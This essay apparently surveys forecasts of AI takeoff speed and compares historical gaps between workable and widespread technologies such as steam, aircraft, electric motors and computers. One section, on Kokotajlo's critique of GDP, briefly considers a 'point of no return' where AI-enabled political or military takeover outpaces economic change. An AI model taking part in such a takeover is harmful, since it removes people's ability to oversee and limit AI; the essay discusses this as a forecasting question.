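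Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of his *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), distinguishes between what AI could do and what it has done by defining two speeds. *Capabilities takeoff speed* is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence. *Impact takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world, such as adding $5 trillion a year to world output, to having a transformative one.

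Davidson expects the speeds of capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff to be related but argues that either could be faster. Regulation and safety concerns might delay the adoption of very capable AI for decades, so a fast capabilities takeoff could be followed by a slow impact takeoff. Alternatively, more advanced systems might be easier to adopt than earlier ones, so their impact would quickly catch up with their capabilities. Davidson thinks impact speed probably matters more but is harder to forecast.

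To measure impact, Davidson uses the time annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%, excluding any recovery from a war or disaster. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This test measures how abruptly growth accelerates, so it doesn't depend on one chosen growth rate. Davidson's historical table has world output doubling every 223 years around 1820, every 83 around 1870 and every 33 around 1913. The doubling time shortened by a factor of two to three at each step, whereas Christiano's boundary case, from four years to one, would be a factor of four.

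Output can also lag behind capabilities because some inputs are physical and thinking can't replace them, such as the materials for a house. In Davidson's model, an unlimited supply of AI thinking would raise GDP only about fourfold if equipment and technology stayed the same.

### Is GDP the wrong thing to watch?

AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that GDP is a poor marker for the events that matter most. He considers the critical date to be the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Some AI capabilities would speed up growth after a delay, and perhaps different ones would lead to a point of no return after a delay of their own. Unless someone can show that both the capabilities and the delays are similar, there is no reason to expect the two events at about the same time.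 The point of no return could come years before or after growth accelerates.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why it might come first. Automating much of the economy requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, but a political faction could afford one brilliant AI adviser that cost a million dollars a day to run. Faster growth also requires new products, factories and robots, which take years to build, while a political or military takeover might be quicker. Rival governments might also hoard their best AI, so that nobody sells it.

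In one historical precedent, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but on Kokotajlo's reading world growth picked up only around 1850. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, replied that growth had already accelerated in Britain, where the population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% between 1500 and 1700. That is a fair point about Britain, but the commenter's figures for Spain, which did much of the early conquering, rose only from 0.11% to 0.13%, so the precedent still partly holds.

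Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* raises the broader problem that a growth figure doesn't show which technologies exist. Even if AI raised world output a hundredfold, nobody could tell from that number whether it had also made molecular nanotechnology possible.

One argument for economic measures is that people can observe them. Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's work also raises the concern about delays, but it acknowledges that growth is easy to measure. By contrast, nobody can directly measure the share of all mental work that AI could do. Economic measures are also hard to game. A developer can train a model on the kinds of questions a benchmark uses, but can do little to change a national statistic based on the transactions of millions of firms and households.

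Official statistics miss some of the value of free services, but probably not enough to hide a takeoff. Nordhaus found that businesses bought 77% of American information technology in 2002, and any gains they made from it would show up in their own output. He estimated the missing value of personal internet use at about $135 billion in 2015, or 0.04 percentage points of growth a year since 1995. His stated assumptions multiply to about $400 billion, but that is still only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

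These measures are more useful if we decide in advance what would count as evidence. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators and uses data up to 2019 to simulate the range of values expected for each without a takeoff. A reading in the top 5% of that range counts as strong evidence of a takeoff, and one in the bottom 20% counts against it. Choosing the indicators still takes judgement. Nordhaus expected the ratio of capital to output to rise as a singularity approached, but the lab left this ratio out because it might rise at first and fall later.

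Kokotajlo's argument is a strong warning against waiting for GDP to show that AI has become dangerous. It is a much weaker objection to using GDP as a test of economic takeoff, because a technology that has not yet changed the economy has not taken off economically, however dangerous it is. Kokotajlo also accepts one economic measure, the stock-market value of the leading AI projects, as a significantly better guide than GDP. Share prices move much earlier than output, but they reflect investors' expectations, which can be wrong.

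## How long have technologies taken to go from workable to widespread?

Hall gave no dates for his phases, so anyone measuring the gap between the two takeoffs has to choose the dates. The choice can change the answer by several decades. Steam took between 33 and about 100 years to get from technical to economic takeoff, depending on what marks economic takeoff, and aircraft took between 15 and 66.

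### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, a reasonable date for steam's technical takeoff, although Hall's entry also includes machine tools and high pressure. Thomas Newcomen's engines had already been in use for decades. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, date the first Newcomen engine to 1712 and the start of regular production to 1717.

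Steam power spread slowly after Watt. In the figures Crafts uses, it did not match water power in Britain until 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower. In the United States, it supplied less power than water until the 1860s. In 1870, mines and cotton mills still used almost half of Britain's steam power, while farms used hardly any.

Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. Arthur Woolf pioneered high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century in Cornwall, where tin mines paid high prices for coal. These engines made economic sense in textile mills only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Work that took 30 pounds of coal in a Newcomen engine took 12.5 in Watt's, 5 in a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in one of the early twentieth. In a typical Lancashire mill, the annual cost of a horsepower of steam was £20.4 in both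 1800 and 1830, then fell to £13.4 by 1850 and £8 by 1870.

Railways grew much faster than stationary engines. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first major line, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track, and in 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30% of a year's GDP.

In 1830–50, railways added 0.16 percentage points a year to productivity growth and stationary steam engines added 0.04. Without railways, steam's contribution would not have passed 0.1 points in that period. Stationary engines passed that level in 1850–70, and they contributed most after 1870, when the railways' contribution had fallen to 0.07.

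Crafts's 2003 working paper puts the delay between Watt's engine and steam's main effect on productivity at about 80 years, and the version published in 2004 puts it at about 100. The two figures are compatible because steam's contribution peaked in 1850–70, 81 to 101 years after Watt's patent.

### Aircraft

The Wrights flew in 1903. The US Post Office began regular airmail service in 1918, so aircraft had a steady paying use within 15 years, though the customer was a government. American airlines carried passengers in the 1920s but depended heavily on Post Office payments for carrying mail. Aviation histories usually name the Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, as the first airliner that could make money from passengers alone.

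Hans von Ohain's engine powered the first jet flight in 1939, and the first jet airliner, the Comet, went into service in 1952. Bento and Wilson date the standard design to 1958, with the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8, and put jets at 2.5% of their potential American market a year later. By 1969, manufacturers had built a tenth of the jets they would eventually make.

| Technology | Marker for economic takeoff | Date | Years after technical takeoff |
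|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (from 1769) | 2.5% of the potential British market | 1802 | 33 |
| | As much horsepower as water in Britain | 1830 | 61 |
| | A tenth of a point a year added to productivity growth | 1830–50 | 61–81 |
| | Peak contribution to productivity growth | 1850–70 | 81–101 |
| Aircraft (from 1903) | Regular US airmail | 1918 | 15 |
| | Airliners that pay from passengers alone | 1936 | 33 |
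| | Jets at 2.5% of their potential US market | 1959 | 56 |
| | A tenth of the eventual number of jets built | 1969 | 66 |

The 1802 date for steam is doubtful. Steam already supplied about 6% of Britain's power in 1760, before Watt's patent, according to the horsepower figures that Crafts reproduces. Bento and Wilson may be measuring steam against a larger market, perhaps one that includes horses.

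The later dates also depend on further inventions. Jets needed a new kind of engine, which had its own technical takeoff, and went from the Comet to 2.5% of the American market in seven years. Railways needed the locomotive. According to Bento and Wilson, the first series of locomotives dates to 1825, and locomotives reached 2.5% of their market 21 years later, in 1846. Counting from Watt or the Wrights gives a much longer gap because it treats the whole chain of inventions as one technology. Hall's table also does this by listing railways under steam power.

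All the aircraft dates are based on how many people used or bought aircraft. A date based on productivity would need a calculation like the one Crafts made for steam.

### From invention to first sale

Two famous cases cannot show what is typical, so several groups of researchers have dated larger samples by fixed rules. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, searched the literature for technologies with good enough data and found 13, including the car, television, nuclear power and solar panels. They dated three points for each:

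- Invention is the first laboratory test of a prototype, anywhere in the world.
- Market introduction is when customers could first buy the product or, for power stations, when the first commercial unit supplied the grid.
- Widespread use is when the number in use first reached 20% of its peak. For power stations, the measure is generating capacity.

They usually measured the last two points in one country that adopted the technology early. The median time from invention to widespread use was 32 years. The LCD television was the fastest at 20 years and the car the slowest at 69. The median was 18 years from invention to market and also 18 years from market to widespread use. (Medians of two parts need not add up to the median of the whole.)

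The time from invention to first sale ranged from five years for the LCD television and the compact fluorescent bulb to 37 years for solar panels. Bell Laboratories made a silicon solar cell in 1954 and used the design the next year to power telephone lines in Georgia. But the first commercial solar installation to supply the German grid did not come until 1991.

In *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, Agarwal and Bayus (2002) studied another sample, made up of 30 consumer and industrial products that firms launched in the United States over 150 years. According to Bento and Wilson, these took longer, an average of 30 years from invention to first sale. *Incubation of an industry*, which cites the same work and one other study, gives 26 to 28 years.

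Much of this wait comes before Hall's technical takeoff, because engineers may not be able to steadily improve a prototype that has worked once in a laboratory. The solar cell is harder to classify, but its technical takeoff could reasonably be dated to the mid-1950s, since it worked outdoors within a year and later panels built on it. Most of the 37 years would then fall between technical and economic takeoff.

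### From first sale to widespread use

Agarwal and Bayus followed the products they studied until sales took off. Bento and Wilson report that this happened an average of 14 years after the first sale.

Products vary widely around the average. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, list the years of low sales for 30 American products. The compact disc player had two such years and the electric blanket had 37. The mean is 14 years, but the median is ten, because a few very slow products pull the mean up. The personal computer was fairly typical. Firms began selling it in 1974 and sold only a few thousand a year at first. In 1982, sales rose by 291% to more than 3 million.

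Bento and Wilson measured a similar period for 16 energy technologies, a category in which they include bicycles, washing machines and mobile phones. They call it the *formative phase*, which runs from a technology's first use to the start of its large-scale growth. They prefer to date its start from the first year in which makers sold the technology as a continuing series, not as a one-off. The phase ends when 2.5% of potential users have adopted the technology. They took that figure from the sociologist Everett Rogers, who classed the first 2.5% of adopters as "innovators", people willing to accept the risks of something new.

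Formative phases lasted 22 years on average, ranging from four years for a method of cracking oil in refineries to 85 for stationary steam engines. Without the steam engine, the other 15 technologies average just under 18 years. The choice of start and end dates affects the average even more, raising it to 75 years when Bento and Wilson used the earliest plausible start and the latest plausible end for each technology.

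Bento and Wilson also compared technologies that could readily replace something people already used with those that needed new infrastructure, institutions or habits. The five ready substitutes averaged 17 years and the six at the other extreme averaged 31. This result is weaker than it looks because they sorted the technologies by judgement and used an 80% confidence level, much looser than the usual 95%. The slow group also includes the stationary steam engine. Without it, that group's average falls to about 20 years, which removes most of the difference.

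*Time to get ready*, a later study by Bento, Wilson and Anadon (2018), gives the claim better support. It used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a technology will leave its formative phase in a given year if it hasn't already. Across 15 energy technologies, being a ready substitute raised that chance more than a lower price or a larger installed base did.

Gross and colleagues found the same pattern in the total time from invention to widespread use. Consumer products that replaced an existing product took a median of 27 years, compared with 35.5 for those that created a new market. The first group included LCD televisions and mobile phones, and the second included cars and video recorders. But the first group had only five products and the second only four, and two of those four, cash cards and video recorders, took less than 30 years.

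They found a larger difference between the four ways of generating electricity, which took a median of 43 years, and the nine products that people or firms use directly, which took 27. One of the four took longer because a European restriction held back gas-fired power stations from 1975 to 1990. Once it ended, Britain's efficient gas turbines reached widespread use in five years.

### One technology, three dates

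Some technologies appear in more than one sample, so we can see how much the definition matters. The first column of dates below comes from Bayus and colleagues, the second from Bento and Wilson, and the third from Gross and colleagues.

| Technology | Sales takeoff | 2.5% of potential users | 20% of peak use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1909 | 1911 | 1954 |
| Mobile phone | 1986 | 1993 | 1999 |
| Nuclear power | – | 1967 | 1980 |
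| Wind power | – | 1992 | 1997 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | – | 2000 | 2008 |

The dates for cars are all American, and both dates for wind power are Danish. The other rows mix countries, so part of the difference in those rows may come from geography.

The two dates for the car are 45 years apart. Gross and colleagues were surprised by how late their date was, since Americans took up the car quickly in the early twentieth century. They use the year when the number of vehicles passed a fifth of its peak. That number kept growing with population and income until it reached 258 million in 2014, and the United States passed a fifth of that, about 52 million, in 1954. By then the car had been changing American life for decades. A rule based on peak use can therefore give a very late date for an unusually successful technology.

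### Which interval is closest to Hall's gap?

None of the samples measures exactly the time between Hall's two takeoffs. Bento and Wilson probably have the closest starting point, because makers who sell a design in series can change it, see how the new version does and try again, which is most of what technical takeoff requires. The match isn't perfect, because Hall classes Newcomen's engines as experimentation even though they were in regular production by 1717. Their end point is much too early, because a technology used by one potential customer in forty will rarely have changed an economy.

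Agarwal and Bayus found 14 years between first sale and sales takeoff. This figure has the same weakness, because a product's sales can take off with little effect on national output, as the electric blanket's eventually did.

Gross and colleagues use a better end point, 20% of peak use, so their second interval, from market to widespread use, is the best single match for the time from workable to widespread. Its median is 18 years. This interval can start too late, as it does for solar panels and the car. They treat the car as reaching the market with the Model T in 1908, although firms had been selling cars since the nineteenth century. Their full interval of 32 years starts too early, because it includes the work needed to turn a laboratory test into a usable machine. A reasonable estimate for technologies that succeed is roughly two or three decades from technical takeoff to 20% of peak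 use.

The economic effect may come even later. Only Crafts's work on steam and the electricity research he cites track a technology's effect on national productivity. Electricity gave its main boost to American growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. That is half the shorter estimate for steam, but well over the 18 years in Gross and colleagues' sample.

Studies of larger changes give longer times. Gross and colleagues cite one estimate that successive technological revolutions since the 1770s took 43 to 66 years to mature, and another that new clusters of energy technologies took 80 to 130 years to dominate the world market. The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool argues that such changes can be quick, citing the spread of nuclear power in France and improved cooking stoves in rural China. Arnulf Grubler and others reply that the quick cases mostly involved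 direct replacements, technologies already proven in other markets, or large and obvious benefits for adopters. Both sides could be right, since they often describe changes of different sizes.

### Why the samples make the gap look short

All three samples include only technologies that succeeded. Gross and colleagues deliberately chose successful technologies, partly because better data exist for them. Bento and Wilson required a technology to have reached the mass market. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?* describes all 30 of Agarwal and Bayus's products as having led to successful new markets. Because some technologies never spread, the averages don't show how long the owner of a workable technology should expect to wait.

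Studying only successful technologies also leaves out some very long waits. Inventors built a wind turbine that generated electricity in 1887 and an electric tricycle in 1891, but Bento and Wilson find no continuing series of wind turbines in Denmark until 1977 and none of electric bicycles in China until 1970. A list of successful technologies drawn up in 1960 would have left out both, and a list drawn up now leaves out any technology still partway through such a long wait.

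These two cases also show that the measured time depends heavily on the starting date. Danish wind power took 15 years to reach 2.5% of its market counting from 1977, but 105 years counting from the first turbine. Hall's definition doesn't settle which starting date is right, because the answer depends on whether the early turbines were a base for steady improvement or a false start.

A second bias affects technologies whose use is still growing. Where a technology had not yet peaked, Gross and colleagues used the latest figure as its peak. If use later rises, the 20% threshold rises too, and so the technology reaches it at a later date. For example, a researcher applying the rule to cars in 1954, when there were 53 million vehicles, would have set the threshold at about 11 million. The United States had passed that by the mid-1920s, so the researcher would have concluded that the car took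 about 40 years instead of 69.

The same thing will probably happen to many of the newer products in the sample. Gross and colleagues point out that older products such as the cathode-ray television, whose use has peaked and declined, look slow by comparison. They also included the LED bulb, but its 24 years is only the time elapsed so far, because it was not yet widespread by their own definition. In 2016, LEDs made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes.

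### Are the gaps getting shorter?

The largest body of evidence on this question measures how long technologies take to reach different countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated *adoption lags*, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The average lag was 45 years.

Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn estimated the date from the shape of its later growth. In their model, each new version of a technology adds less to output as more versions come into use, so growth is fast at first and then levels off. If growth is levelling off more sharply in one country than in another at the same date, the technology must have arrived there more recently. They fitted this curve to American data, then looked for the starting date that made it fit each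 of the other countries.

In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, the average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 47 years, and the median was 35. For steamships and motor ships, which an American inventor's 1788 steamboat patent preceded, the estimated arrival dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The method gave a plausible and precise date for only 836 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, and the average and median exclude the rest.

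An adoption lag is a poor measure of Hall's gap because it starts at invention and ends when a country begins to use the technology, which may be long before use is widespread. It also gives a country that adopted late as much weight as one that adopted early. But adoption lags are useful for seeing a trend. In the 2008 draft, technologies invented ten years later had lags 4.3 years shorter on average. Lags shortened at almost the same rate before and after 1950, so computers and the internet didn't start the trend.

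Economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization have extended this work. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) covers 31 technologies and 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Date of invention used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger rail | 1825 | 78 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 28 |
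| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The time technologies take to go from workable to widespread has fallen, but the most recent figures exaggerate the decline. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, but solar power from the first silicon cell and electric cars from a General Motors prototype. Their figures therefore include the years of development before launch for solar power and electric cars but not for 4G. The 4G data also measure how many people live within reach of a network rather than how many use it.

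A technology's age also limits how long its observed lag can be. The data end in 2023, so no observed 4G lag could exceed 14 years, and countries where 4G arrived late or not at all would have had too little data to be included. For passenger rail, long lags had nearly two centuries to appear. This makes new technologies look faster in any comparison with old ones.

Fink and colleagues report that lags fell by about 6% with each later year of invention after 1990, compared with about 1% before. The 6% figure is based entirely on three generations of mobile network, all dated from a commercial launch. It would be unwise to expect the same of technologies that need factories, roads or power lines.

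The trend toward shorter lags is also weaker in rich countries, where a new technology usually first changes an economy. Across the whole period, lags in advanced economies shortened by 0.7% for each year later that a technology was invented, compared with 1.2% in developing economies. At those rates, lags halve over about a century of inventions in advanced economies and less than 60 years in developing ones. Much of the overall decline therefore comes from poorer countries catching up, so it is less informative about how quickly the leading countries turn a workable technology into a widespread one.

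In the list of American products from Bayus and colleagues, the 15 launched before 1945 had low sales for an average of 19 years before taking off, compared with nine years for the 15 launched later. But the list is biased towards successes, because a product launched in the 1980s had to take off within about two decades to be included.

Bento and Wilson found no clear acceleration over time in the energy technologies they studied. Excluding the stationary steam engine, formative phases averaged about 20 years when they began before 1914 and about 17 years when they began after 1945. The shortest phases, for oil cracking and jet aircraft, came in the middle of the period and were linked to the Second World War. A later study by Bento and colleagues also found long formative phases in the countries that followed the first adopters, and signs of acceleration only in the regions that started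 last.

Only three technologies can be compared on how long they took to affect productivity. Steam took 80 to 100 years from Watt's engine, and electricity took about 40 from its first power stations. Between 1974 and 1990, about 25 to 40 years after the first stored-program computers, information technology in the United States was already contributing more than steam ever had. The delay was much shorter for electricity than for steam, but these dates are too rough to show whether it shortened again with computers.

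## Why does economic takeoff come later?

A machine can work well enough for engineers to improve it and still be a bad purchase for almost everyone. Steam power, for example, was no cheaper for a Lancashire mill in 1830 than in 1800. Before such a technology spreads, someone has to make it better and cheaper, and buyers have to stop waiting for the next model. Users may also have to rebuild their workplaces, which can take longer than all the other steps.

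### Early versions and patient buyers

In "Uncertainty and Technological Change", a paper in a conference volume edited by Fuhrer and Little, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argues that most of the uncertainty about a new technology remains after the first successful innovation. In his view, new technologies arrive in a primitive state, and nobody can yet tell what the later versions will be good for. He objects to the idea, which he traces to Schumpeter, that the first success settles all the important doubts and everyone afterwards merely copies it.

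The economist Bronwyn Hall (2003), who is not the Hall of the five phases, summarises Rosenberg's related point that people learn about an innovation by using it in different settings, and that makers use those lessons to improve it. The start is slow because makers need lessons from users, but most users don't want the innovation until makers have improved it.

Rosenberg also pointed out, in a 1976 article on technological expectations, that rapid improvement can delay adoption. Suppose a machine costs $1,000, its price falls by 20% a year, and a buyer would gain $150 from each year of use over the next ten years. Buying now brings $1,500 of benefits for $1,000, a profit of $500. Waiting one year gives up $150 but saves $200, so the profit rises to $550. Waiting two years raises it to $560. After that, the price falls by less than $150 a year, so further delay reduces the profit.

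Prices did fall this fast in some markets. Bayus and colleagues report that personal computer prices fell by an average of 20% a year between 1974 and 1982, the year sales took off. But this kind of waiting probably explains only a few years of delay. In the example, even a buyer who gains $100 a year, and so would only just break even by buying today, should buy after four years.

### Do falling prices or new firms set off sales?

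Two studies differ on how important price is to the timing of sales takeoff. Golder and Tellis (1997) studied 31 new consumer durables and found that falling prices made sales take off sooner. Agarwal and Bayus applied a hazard model to 30 products and found that the entry of new firms explained the timing better than price or any other factor they tested.

Their explanation, like Rosenberg's, starts from the poor quality of the first versions. New firms improve the product and adapt it to particular groups of buyers. They may also supply things that a single pioneer could not easily provide. MIT Sloan Management Review's examples are shops for sewing machines, and roads and filling stations for cars. Falling prices can hardly have caused takeoff in some markets. Sales of turbojet engines, for example, rose while their prices were also rising.

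Differences between the two samples may explain part of the disagreement. Golder and Tellis studied only consumer durables, for which price plausibly matters a good deal. Agarwal and Bayus included industrial products such as turbojets and piezoelectric crystals, and found that price cuts mattered least where research and development cost the most.

It is also hard to tell whether new firms cause a takeoff or enter because they expect one. The number of firms rose before sales did in every market Agarwal and Bayus studied, but firms might have entered because they could see that demand was about to grow. In an average year before takeoff, 81% of the firms making compact disc players were new to the market, compared with 6% of those making electric blankets. This difference doesn't show that entry causes takeoff, because a market that takes off within two years has had no time to accumulate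 older firms.

Bayus and colleagues tried to separate the causes of takeoff using a model in which price and the entry of new firms affect each other. New competitors pushed prices down, but rapidly falling prices discouraged more firms from entering. A pioneering firm that cuts prices sharply to win customers could therefore delay the takeoff. Growth in the number of patents, which the researchers treated as a sign of technical opportunity, encouraged firms to enter.

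These results explain when people start buying a product in large numbers, but they do little to explain why the economic effects might follow decades later. The electric motor is the best-documented case of such a delay.

### How factories took up the electric motor

In a steam-powered factory, one central engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling on every floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or even the whole factory.

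Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery the following year. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories adopted electric power over the next half-century. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At one Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Small workshops could save money this way because small steam engines wasted fuel, but for most large factories steam was still cheaper.

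In the 1890s some firms replaced the long shafts with *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so a department could run or stop on its own. By 1892, General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel made up only 0.5–3% of the cost of a factory's output, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost.

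*Unit drive* gave each machine its own motor and removed the shafts. It usually cost more to install than group drive, partly because it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity. Its benefit was that owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes through the space where the shafts had hung, let in daylight through the roof, and extend a department without rehanging anything. F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, told a technical meeting in 1901 that output often rose by 20–30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. His reports came from keen early users, so a typical factory probably gained less, but even a quarter of that gain would have been worth far more than the coal.

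| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

These figures, which Devine collected for American manufacturing, show that installing motors was not enough to raise productivity quickly. Motors' share of the total rose slightly more in the decade before 1919 than in the decade after, but output per hour rose by only 12% in the first period and by 72% in the second. Devine argues that this is because unit drive became the usual arrangement only after the First World War. Nobody counted how many factories used each system, so he infers the timing from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of electricity supply.

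### What held back the redesigned factory

Engineers foresaw early that each machine would have its own motor, but they underestimated how long the change would take. In 1904, the engineer G. S. Dunn declared that even very small machines would "soon" have one. More than twenty years later, a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive, in which one motor runs several machines, for many jobs. The economic historian Paul David calls this mistake "technological presbyopia", which means seeing the distant future more clearly than the obstacles on the way.

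One obstacle was that toolmakers had built machines for belts and pulleys. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models for individual motors. Another obstacle was the power supply. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. By 1919, they bought the electricity for 57% of it, because electricity companies had installed large steam turbines and built wider networks.

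Customers also had to learn what to do with the motors. In 1905, the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and provided the engineering work for free. It probably would not have needed to do this if manufacturers could have benefited just by plugging in a motor.

The most stubborn obstacle was that the old factories still worked. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to owners who could not profit by replacing serviceable plant. A hypothetical example shows why this could be sensible:

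- An existing steam-driven factory costs $90,000 a year to run. A redesigned electric one would cost $70,000 to run, plus $30,000 a year to pay for the building and machines. The owner saves $10,000 a year by keeping the old factory.
- A newcomer has to pay for a building either way. If a new steam-driven factory costs $25,000 a year on top of its $90,000 running costs, the newcomer saves $15,000 a year by choosing electricity.

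An owner who kept an old plant and one who built a new plant could both be making the right decision, with the same technology in the same year. The better factory therefore spread only as fast as old plants wore out and firms built new ones. In the meantime, many owners added motors to the equipment they already had. They were paying for two systems without getting most of the benefits of either, which helps explain why output per unit of capital kept falling until 1919.

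After about 1914, electricity prices fell, and in the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants. Total factor productivity, the remainder *A* in growth accounting, had grown by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for three decades, but from 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. David and Wright find an acceleration in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

Higher wages may also have contributed to the acceleration in productivity growth. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a new reason to use workers efficiently. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's 1990 paper on electrification, attributes about half of the acceleration to the spread of motors that drove machinery directly. That estimate is based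 on a comparison between industries, so it could include gains from other improvements that the same industries were making.

Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and its manufacturing productivity grew faster after 1929 than in the five years before. This timing fits an explanation based on cheap power. But British manufacturing productivity grew only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, so electricity did not produce a surge as large as the American one everywhere it arrived.

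### Computers and the productivity paradox

In a July 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Firms had spent heavily on computers while productivity growth fell sharply. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) estimates that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966 but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989.

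Crafts estimated that information technology was adding 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in this period, which makes the remark less mysterious. Computers could have been raising growth while something else sharply reduced it. It remained puzzling that so much new equipment had not done more to offset the decline.

Bad measurement explains only a little of the productivity slowdown. David reports that the economy's shift towards services with hard-to-measure output accounts for only about 12% of it. His preferred explanation was that computers in the 1980s had reached roughly the stage that motors had reached around 1900. Computers provided about 0.6% of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and still only 14% in 1990. He notes that, by simple algebra, a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth only after its use passes the halfway mark.

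The economist Jack Triplett objected that computer prices had fallen too fast for electricity to be a useful guide. David replied with an estimate that the price of using computers, including software, fell by about 8% a year between 1987 and 1993. Electricity prices had fallen by about 7% a year in the decade after 1902 and by 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Triplett thought the computer estimate was too low. David's better answer was that price did not determine the pace of change in either case, because firms had to change how they worked, and lower prices speed that up only a little.

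Many firms seemed to have merely replaced typewriters with computers. Support, training and lost time could raise the cost of owning a personal computer to ten times its purchase price. General-purpose machines had also replaced systems built for particular jobs, such as dedicated word processors. Office workers could now produce much better-looking letters, but they had to deal with style sheets, file servers and backups, and the organisation around them often had not changed.

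Output per hour in American business had grown by about 1.5% a year since the early 1970s, but then grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to about 2005. By Crafts's figures, information technology contributed 1.1 percentage points a year more to this growth in 1996–2001 than before 1990, enough to explain most of the increase.

Economists disagreed about whether this was the payoff David had been expecting. Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that the lasting improvement was confined to the manufacture of durable goods, especially computers, and that a boom explained the rest. David was also cautious. He pointed out that statisticians adjusted the prices of computers for quality, but not the prices of most of what computer users produced, which may have overstated computer makers' productivity gains relative to their customers'. Gordon's argument became harder to defend when productivity kept rising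 quickly through the 2001 recession, with large gains in retailing and wholesaling, which use computers heavily.

Those gains did not last either. American productivity growth fell back below 1.5% a year in the following decade, and productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries, according to *The Productivity J-Curve*, a set of lecture slides (Syverson, 2022). The surge from electric motors was also brief. Productivity growth in American manufacturing dropped from over 5% a year in the 1920s to just under 2% between 1929 and 1937. Sceptics can read the recent slowdown as the end of a modest, one-off benefit, but few people conclude from the earlier one that electricity was unimportant.

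### The productivity J-curve

When a firm redesigns its work around a new technology, it spends money on training, new procedures, in-house software and other things that accountants rarely record as assets. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) show how this spending can make measured productivity growth look too low or too high.

A hypothetical company has 100 workers, each of whom makes $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, it moves ten of them off production to redesign the business. The redesign then raises output by 5% for five years before becoming obsolete.

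| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Measured output | Measured output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $10.0 million | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $9.0 million | $90,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9.0 million | $90,000 |
| 3–7 | 100 | 0 | $10.5 million | $105,000 |
| 8 | 100 | 0 | $10.0 million | $100,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in year 1 and jumps by almost 17% in year 3, but both changes are misleading. In the first two years, the company still produces $10 million a year, counting $9 million of goods and $1 million spent building a new asset. From year 3 it uses that asset, so part of the extra output is a return on earlier spending. The $2.5 million gain covers the $2 million cost and a return of about 7% a year. A full set of accounts would show an ordinary investment and no change in the company's underlying efficiency.

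For a whole economy, the error in the growth rate of productivity is

$$g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{measured}} = \left(\frac{\lambda}{z} - 1\right)\frac{zI}{Y}\,(g_I - g_K)$$

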